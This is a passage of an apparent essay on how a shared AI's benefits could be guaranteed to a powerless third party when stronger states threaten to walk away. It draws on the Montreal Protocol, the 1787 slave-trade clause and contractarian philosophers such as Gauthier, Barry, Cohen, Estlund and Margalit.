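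A reserve fund is another solution. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes Petrosyan's 1979 method for spreading the gains from cooperation over time so that an agreement stays acceptable throughout. In the example, A could pay 19.9 units a year into a fund from the start. After eight years, the fund's investments would top up A's payments to the full 30. A would keep 80.1 units every year, slightly more than it could get by leaving. But A would pay as much each year as it would for an immediate floor of about 20, so it would lose the early savings that made delay attractive to an impatient principal.

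Ray recognises this conflict. Lehrer and Pauzner find that when two parties differ in patience, an efficient agreement rewards the impatient one early. The risk of broken promises, however, is a reason for delaying rewards to the party that might leave. If that party is also the impatient one, the two principles conflict, and Ray doesn't establish which is stronger. Choosing a rising floor means assuming that the first is stronger.

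A rising floor can still work if the shared AI's output grows faster than the floor. Suppose the share of the powerful party, A, before the floor rises from 50 units to 90 over eight years, while the value of leaving rises from 45 to 60. A floor that takes 30% in the eighth year leaves A with 63 units. A gives up more than it used to, but it is still better off than before and better off than it would be alone.

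### Starting small

A gradual schedule may have a separate advantage if the principals don't know whether they can trust each other. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models two partners who choose the stakes of their relationship and can each cooperate or betray the other. Neither knows the other's character at first, and they raise the stakes from a low level as they learn. Watson finds that starting small is the only outcome that survives a strict test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate. In a companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, partners who can commit to a plan quickly learn each other's character, and trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first.

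This favours starting the floor low rather than at zero. If A owes C nothing for eight years, B and C's advocates can't learn in that time whether A will deliver what it owes. With a small floor in the first year, they could see whether A delivers on time and lets inspectors in. The steps also need to be fairly even, because if the floor jumps from 1 unit to 30, an untrustworthy principal can deliver the 1 unit for years to earn a good reputation and leave just before the jump.

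Watson's partners have more to gain from each other as the stakes rise, whereas a higher floor requires A and B to give up more for C's benefit. To copy Watson's arrangement, the principals would have to pair each rise in the floor with an increase in something they want, such as more computing time or access to a more capable model.

### Two historical delays

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries, which used most of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals, to cut first, and gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits. Article 5 offered this delay to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms a head each year, so that they could meet basic domestic needs. Governments later agreed a timetable that required industrial countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known group of these chemicals, by 1996 and developing countries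 to do so by 2010, with a few exemptions. Developing countries had to freeze their CFC use in 1999, halve it by 2005 and cut it by 85% by 2007.

Developing countries wanted the delay, and industrial countries accepted it. The delay exposed everyone to more ultraviolet light, including people in the countries that benefited, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and thin the ozone layer. But most of those people had a government at the talks.

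Developing countries reported that they had ended nearly all CFC production and use by 2010. Somebody later broke the rules. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one of the gases, CFC-11, and other researchers traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. According to a 2022 UN scientific assessment, the ozone layer should recover to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

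Leaving the Montreal Protocol had become less attractive by the time its obligations rose. Manufacturers had developed substitutes, so a country that left in 2010 to keep making CFCs would have been protecting an obsolete industry. Leaving also meant facing the treaty's trade restrictions and losing help from the Multilateral Fund.

The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, a delay agreed without the people it harmed. At the convention of 1787, delegates from South Carolina and Georgia warned that their states wouldn't join a union that could ban the trade. A committee proposed to protect it until 1800, and Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina moved to extend this to 1808. James Madison objected that "twenty years will produce all the mischief that can be apprehended", but the extension passed by seven states to four, with votes from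 New England. New England's merchants wanted laws on shipping, and as part of the wider compromise the convention dropped a requirement, which southern delegates had wanted, that such laws pass Congress by a two-thirds majority. The Constitution also barred any amendment to the slave-trade clause before 1808.

The states agreed to this delay, but it harmed the Africans whom traders captured and sold in the meantime. South Carolina had suspended slave imports in 1787 but reopened the trade in 1803. Customs records for Charleston, its main port, list 39,075 Africans landed between 1804 and 1807. A known deadline can encourage people to do as much of something as they can before it is banned, and the principals of a shared AI might similarly hurry to take land or data from C before its floor took effect.

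The Constitution allowed Congress to ban the import of enslaved people from 1808 but didn't require it to. Congress passed the ban in March 1807, and it took effect on the first permitted day, 1 January 1808. Smuggling continued on a smaller scale. The law didn't guarantee freedom to the people smugglers brought in, and left the states to decide what happened to them, which could include selling them.

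The ban changed little for people already enslaved in the United States. Their number rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, and slaveholders and traders forced roughly a million of them to move from the older states to the cotton states. The ban also suited slaveholders in Virginia and Maryland, who sold people to the cotton states and faced less competition without imports. When southern states left the Union in 1861 to preserve slavery, their own constitution kept the ban on importing people from Africa.

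Both obligations took effect on time, and by then powerful parties had less to lose from them than when they asked for the delay. That supports the condition that staying must still be better for the powerful party than leaving, although two cases can't establish it. The amount of protection depended on what the parties had written down. Developing countries had accepted a series of binding cuts, whereas the American states had agreed only that Congress might act later, and only on imports. C's position is closer to that of the people in the American case, so its advocates should want the original agreement to include the full floor and let it start without another vote.

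### Binding the future

The principals could write the date into the AI's objective, so that from the ninth year the AI would reject any policy that left C below the full floor, whatever A and B wanted. This avoids relying on a future government to keep an old promise, but it works only if A and B can't retrain the AI or build another one. Making the AI resist all changes would be dangerous, because nobody could then correct a badly written floor.

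Somebody also has to decide what the clause means years later. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies two approaches in a trading game in which AI agents negotiate contracts before playing. In one, a program automatically enforces structured terms. In the other, the agents' conversation is the contract, and a judge interprets it when a dispute or a payment comes up. A fixed formula for C's floor would be hard to distort but might miss a new kind of harm. A judge could recognise that harm, but A and B would then have a reason to influence the judge.

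Forethought suggests that each state could also commit itself by authorizing an AI system to retaliate in proportion if the other side breaks the deal, or to damage its own side's assets if its own government breaks it. Forethought compares the first option to "Dead Hand", a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, and admits that each state would struggle to verify what the other's system does. These systems protect C only if a breach of C's floor triggers them. Even then, A and B could agree to switch both systems off and share what they saved.

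Joint enforcement has the same weakness if A and B control the enforcer, but it can be built up gradually, which suits a phased floor. Forethought suggests that states could gradually merge some functions, partly to make conflict between them less thinkable, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. If A and B merged their chip supplies and research laboratories during the grace period, each would find it harder to leave by the time the floor rose.

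Staged renegotiation requires the principals to agree on less at the start. They could set a floor for 20 years and promise to negotiate the next one before it expires. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a precedent. The treaty allowed for a review after 30 years because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. That case went well, and in 1991 the members signed a protocol that banned mining. But they gave up little, because little mining was in prospect. Forethought warns that in a contest over AI, the stronger side would dictate the new terms, and both sides might race beforehand to become the stronger one. Ray argues that under any schedule, if the parties reopen the terms every year with the same bargaining power, only constant terms can last, so a postponed rise would never come.

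C's protection depends largely on what happens if the talks fail. If the old floor lapses, A and B can end that protection by doing nothing. If the higher floor takes effect automatically unless everyone, including a trustee for C, agrees to change it, delay no longer helps them.

Some technical designs can't support a rising floor. Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet", under which the rules built into AI chips can only become more permissive. Owners could choose whether to install each update, so they would install only those that gave them more freedom. That choice protects them from abusive new rules, but no principal would install an update that raised C's floor. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet is unreasonable in many cases, because new evidence may call for stricter rules.

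The basic design allows stricter rules, but every approver must sign an update, so A or B could veto a rise in the floor. A majority could then keep extending the old rules, including the old floor. C would be safer if the first version of the rules contained the whole schedule of increases and any postponement needed the signature of C's trustee.

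## Should protections yield to a threat to leave?

Suppose side payments and delays have failed, and State A still says it will build its own AI if C's floor is above 35 units. A's walk-away payoff of 40 is good evidence that it would do so. But no estimate of A's payoff can establish that C is entitled to no more than 35, because that is a moral judgement. It requires a further principle, most likely that fair terms must leave every party at least as well off as it would be with no agreement.

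### Justice as a bargain

Contractarian theories of justice, which are based on the terms self-interested people would accept, start from this principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy equates their starting point with the "no agreement position" in bargaining theory, but the theories differ on what that position should include.

In *The Limits of Liberty*, the economist James Buchanan (1975) starts from what people would really get without law. He imagines two people on an island who each divide their effort between producing food, guarding it and stealing the other's, until neither can gain by changing the mix. The result may be very unequal. Both can then gain by agreeing to guard and steal less, and this disarmament is their first contract. But a person who lives better by stealing than by working won't sign until the other hands over some goods. If one side is strong enough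 to dominate, the contract may resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for a little more than bare subsistence.

Buchanan included slavery to make the model general, and his main aim was to explain how rights could arise among unequal people. But he also judges a situation good to the extent that it lets people get what they want within the limits of mutual agreement. By that standard, A does nothing wrong by refusing a floor above 35. A deal that gave C only 5 units would also meet the standard, since C would be no worse off than in a race.

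The philosopher David Gauthier rejects this starting point. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), he argues that nobody may bring to the bargain an advantage gained by making someone else worse off. He calls this rule the proviso and traces it to John Locke's condition that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post about the book, quotes his example of someone who seizes the products of another person's labour and then says "let's make a deal". The victim may have to accept the deal but won't comply with it voluntarily.

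To see what the proviso changes, suppose 9 of the 40 units A expects from a race, and 3 of the 25 B expects, would come from diverting C's water and electricity to their data centres.

| | A | B | C | Highest floor that leaves A and B no worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual walk-away payoffs | 40 | 25 | 5 | 35 |
| Payoffs without what A and B take from C | 31 | 22 | 17 | 47 |

For Gauthier, the second row is the one that matters morally, but A still acts on the first. If the floor is 40 and A's share is 35, A gets 4 units more than the proviso entitles it to but 5 less than it would get in a race, so it leaves. A and B can therefore block any floor between 35 and 47, but only by counting what they would take from C.

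The correction may need to be larger, because a race also exposes C to a one-in-six chance of catastrophe, and A arguably can't claim gains it makes by imposing that danger. A would answer that B will race anyway. Gauthier lets people worsen others' position when they must do so to avoid worsening their own, so a state that races purely in self-defence has some excuse for endangering C, but not for taking C's water.

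### What the powerless can claim

The proviso gives C a claim to 17 units, but not to the 30 extra units from the shared AI, because A and B produce those by cooperating and C contributes nothing.

The political philosopher Brian Barry thought this discredited the whole approach, which he named "justice as mutual advantage". People who have nothing to offer and can't do any damage get nothing from the bargain, yet most of us think justice matters most where power is most unequal. Barry instead looked for terms that nobody could reasonably reject, whatever their bargaining strength. C could reasonably reject a split that would leave its people hungry on 17 units while A and B divided 83.

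Gauthier accepted that people who can't contribute fall outside a morality founded on mutual benefit, though others may care for them out of affection. The proviso is also less secure for C than it looks. Gauthier defends it as a condition on the positions from which people bargain, and argues that cooperation without it tends to be unstable. But C won't be bargaining, and it can't destabilise an agreement between A and B.

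Later contractarians have tried to do better. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, which builds on work by the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf, separates three complaints. The first is that mutual advantage can't protect vulnerable people. The paper replies that one possible case of protection is enough to refute this, and that Vanderschraaf supplies one. The second is that mutual advantage can't guarantee protection. The paper concedes this, so defenders of mutual advantage must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice. The third concerns whether protection is likely, which remains a matter for research.

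A and B could protect C by each announcing that it will cooperate only as long as the other pays its part of C's floor. If the floor is 30, both do better by paying than by racing, so both pay, although C has given them nothing. But they could just as easily cooperate on condition that neither gives C more than 5. Both would then be richer, so mutual advantage allows the floor of 30 but gives them no reason to prefer it.

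### Who makes the premise true

The philosopher G. A. Cohen approached threats through an argument about tax. In 1988 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of such cuts say that talented people then work harder and the poor benefit. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, Cohen (1991) doesn't dispute this prediction, but asks how the argument sounds when the talented people make it themselves.

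Cohen's starkest comparison is with a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that he won't return the child unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. A family friend can make the same argument in good faith, and Cohen agrees that parents often should pay. The kidnapper can't decently make it, because he makes the second premise true and could make it false by letting the child go.

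Cohen builds a general test from this. A policy has a "comprehensive" justification only if every member of society could offer the argument for it to every other member. The argument fails if the speaker can't justify the behaviour it assumes.

An adviser to C could reason that C should have as much protection as possible, that A will build its own AI if the floor is above 35, and that C should therefore settle for 35. When A gives C the same argument, C can ask why A would build its own. A could answer that it would get 40 units, but that explains the choice without justifying it. A may have a better answer, such as that it needs the 40 units to feed its people, or that it believes it is entitled to whatever it can make with its own chips and engineers. Cohen says that his criticism no longer applies when people add a claim of entitlement or desert, though he doesn't accept such claims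 himself. C can then challenge A's need or entitlement, and A has to argue for it instead of pointing to what it will do.

Speakers can avoid the question by talking about themselves in the third person. Cohen noticed that British academics who wanted higher pay and were tempted to emigrate tended to say that "academics will go abroad". A government whose party controls the legislature does something similar when it tells C that the legislature will never ratify a higher floor.

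A could also refuse to answer. Cohen imagines Moscow's generals telling Lithuania's independence movement to give up to avoid bloodshed that the generals themselves would start. If the generals won't justify that intention, they treat the Lithuanians as people they owe no reasons. Many governments treat foreigners this way, and Cohen leaves open how far the duty to give reasons extends. His test therefore won't persuade someone who thinks A owes C no explanation.

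The comparison with kidnapping also has limits. A kidnapper has taken someone's child, while a state that builds its own AI may have taken nothing from anyone. Cohen himself sees major differences between withholding a hostage and withholding labour, and *Incentives, Offers, and Community* (Frye 2017) defends incentives against his charge that they conflict with community. A could say that it is offering C 35 units and will leave C alone if the deal fails. That would be a fair reply if A's project did leave C alone. But if the project would take 9 units from C and might kill everyone, "I will build my own" is much closer to a threat.

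### Unwilling or unable

A might protest that it has no choice, because no government could accept less than it can get alone. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, grants that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But he counts people as able to do something provided they would tend to succeed if they tried and didn't give up. He gives the example of Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to bring himself to deal with it properly. Bill's selfishness doesn't release him from his duty to do so, and it wouldn't even if everyone were as selfish.

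By this definition, A can accept a floor of 40, even if it doesn't want to, because the shared AI produces 100 units. A floor of 120 would be impossible. Some possible floors might still be too demanding, and Estlund allows that an unreasonably demanding requirement may not be binding. Suppose A needed 20 units to meet its people's basic needs and B needed 15. A floor above 65 would leave at least one of them short, and that state would have a moral objection as well as a motive to leave.

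Governments also owe special care to their own citizens. Estlund says that if parents may put their own children first, human nature alone can't be the reason. A would likewise have to show that its duties to its citizens justify keeping 40 units, when 35 would already meet their needs. Southwood, another philosopher, thinks Estlund's objection fails as it stands but points towards a better one.

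Even so, C's advocates should not necessarily insist on 40. Estlund borrows the case of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it, but who will never write it if he accepts. Arguably he should decline. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, calls a duty like this "concessive" because it arises only from the professor's failure to do what he should have done. In the same way, A may have a duty to accept a floor of 40 and stay, while C's advocates, knowing that A won't, should settle for 35.

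Cohen took a similar view of the principle, associated with John Rawls, that inequalities are just if they help the worst off. In *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009), the philosopher Chris Bertram recalls telling Cohen that the principle was really a compromise with injustice that we sometimes have to make, and says Cohen agreed.

Whether C's 35 is a fair share or a concession matters in practice. Suppose A's prospects in a race worsen and its walk-away payoff falls to 30. Those who accepted 35 only because A would have left can now ask for 40, which A and B can provide with 5 units to spare, while those who thought 35 was all C deserved have no reason to reopen the agreement.

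### Compromises to refuse

The philosopher Avishai Margalit sets a limit to such concessions in *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace* (2006). He calls a compromise "rotten" if it establishes or maintains a political order with systematic cruelty and humiliation as permanent features. Humiliation here means treating people as if they weren't human. The victims usually have no part in the agreement, and C is in the same position. Margalit thinks morality depends on recognising a shared humanity, so a regime that denies it attacks morality itself. He thinks people should refuse a rotten compromise even if it would bring peace, unless it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation.

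Margalit tests this on the American constitutional bargain of 1787, which required states to return people who escaped from slavery and protected the import of enslaved people until 1808. He thinks it fair to hold the founders responsible because abolition was already a "live option", one that a significant number of people supported. He asks whether they could honestly have believed that the union would help to end slavery, and how long that would take. He allows a generation at most, because beyond that the founders would be sacrificing the lives of people already enslaved for the sake of people born later.

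James Madison, who had objected to the twenty-year delay, later defended it by arguing that the old arrangement let states import enslaved people forever. He was comparing the deal with no deal, as a principal does when testing an offer. Margalit rejects this comparison as a sufficient defence because it would excuse any length of cruelty as long as the alternative was slightly longer. Given how short enslaved people's lives were, he thinks twenty years already strained the limit of what he could accept.

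The lectures don't reach a final verdict. In a later talk, *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, Margalit (2009) compares recognizing slavery to a cockroach in soup, which spoils the whole bowl. The legal scholar Sanford Levinson applies the same test and also finds the Constitution's protection of slavery rotten. *The Cost of Compromise and the Covenant with Death* argues that northern delegates gave southern delegates most or all of what they asked for on slavery. If so, the northerners may have conceded more than was needed to keep the southern states in the Union.

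Under Margalit's rule, whether a floor can yield depends on what it protects. Lowering C's income from 40 units to 35 may be shabby, but Margalit accepts shabby compromises for the sake of peace. Suppose instead that A will build its own AI unless the agreement lets it use the shared one to run forced labour camps in C. C's advocates should then let A leave, unless A would run far worse camps on its own.

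The exception may be too narrow. It covers only cruelty and humiliation, and Margalit defines cruelty as wilful, so it leaves out an accident in a race, which could kill everyone. Read strictly, his rule requires C's advocates to accept a one-in-six chance of that rather than sign. Some of the people facing the camps might agree, but others would surely prefer to live and resist, and the rule takes no account of what they want.

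### A lower floor that holds

Consequentialists judge actions by their results, so they would ask what C ends up with. Insisting on 40 because C deserves it leaves C with 5 units instead of 35, and C's advocates don't bear that loss.

The political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson defend a less strict version of this. According to Starr's *Cockroaches and Compromise*, they generally favour any compromise that improves on the status quo, unless it would block a greater improvement later, and they find Margalit's limit of one generation arbitrary. Starr agrees that the limit is arbitrary but worries that their rule gives politicians no sense that some deals are forbidden.

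A good result also may not cancel the wrong. *political compromise and dirty hands* (2022) calls compromises "dirty compromises" when people ought to make them despite the wrongdoing they involve. If a floor of 35 is a dirty compromise, A and B could still owe C the missing 5 units, even though C's advocates were right to sign.

A common reply is that yielding to one threat invites the next. *Racial Equality Compromises*, a law review article, draws on American history to warn that compromises over racial equality embolden dominant groups and endanger long-term change. *justice for we but not for me* (2009), which discusses Cohen's kidnapper, points out that a general policy of paying ransoms may be prudent, but that publicising it may encourage other criminals. C's advocates can hardly keep their concessions secret, since the floor is part of the agreement.

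Whether C benefits from its advocates' firmness depends on how many negotiations remain. Suppose the advocates face a series of them. In each, the principals could accept a floor of 35 but have publicly vowed to leave over anything above 25. If the advocates always yield, C gets 25 each time. If they refuse the first time, C gets 5 from that negotiation, then 35 from each of the rest if the other principals stop making such vows. Over three negotiations, both approaches give C 75 units in total, but over ten, firmness gives C 320 and yielding gives 250.

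If there is only one negotiation, firmness leaves C 20 units worse off, with no later gain. That may well be true of a shared AI, because whoever wins the race after a breakdown may never need to negotiate again. Firmness also works only against threats that principals choose to make. It can't change what A would actually get by building alone. And if there are several negotiations concerning different populations, the people in the first one go without so that others can be protected. Margalit's objection to sacrificing one generation for the next applies to them too.

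### One unit too many

Finally, suppose C's advocates are considering a floor of 36. A and B will sign at 35, but A will leave at 36.

| View | Does C have a claim to 36? | What should its advocates do? |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan | No, because A and B won't both agree to it | Take what both will sign |
| Gauthier | Only to 17, though A can't complain about losing what it would take from C | Take 35, which is more than C can demand |
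| Barry | Yes, if A and B couldn't reasonably reject it | Keep the claim, even if they have to sign for less |
| Cohen | Perhaps, and A's intention to leave is no argument against it | Perhaps take 35, as parents may pay a ransom |
| Estlund | Perhaps, and A's unwillingness doesn't cancel it | Perhaps take 35 as a concession |
| Margalit | It depends on what the last unit protects | Take 35 unless that leaves people in systematic cruelty and humiliation |
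| Consequentialist | Only so far as the claim improves results | Take 35 unless A is almost certain to back down |

By insisting on 36, C gains one unit if A backs down and loses 30 if A leaves. Insisting is therefore worthwhile only if C is "almost certain" that A will back down, meaning the chance is above 30 in 31, or about 97%. The calculation changes if holding firm would deter enough later threats.

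Margalit's answer could differ sharply from the others. If the 36th unit would free the last people in forced labour, he would let the agreement fail rather than give up that unit, unless a race would bring much worse cruelty and humiliation.

Most of the other views allow C's advocates to sign at 35, but they disagree again once A's position weakens. Suppose A's walk-away payoff drops from 40 to 39 a year later, which frees one unit. On Buchanan's view, A and B may divide that unit between themselves. If C's claim to 36 was sound, Barry, Cohen and Estlund would have reason to say that the unit belongs to C.
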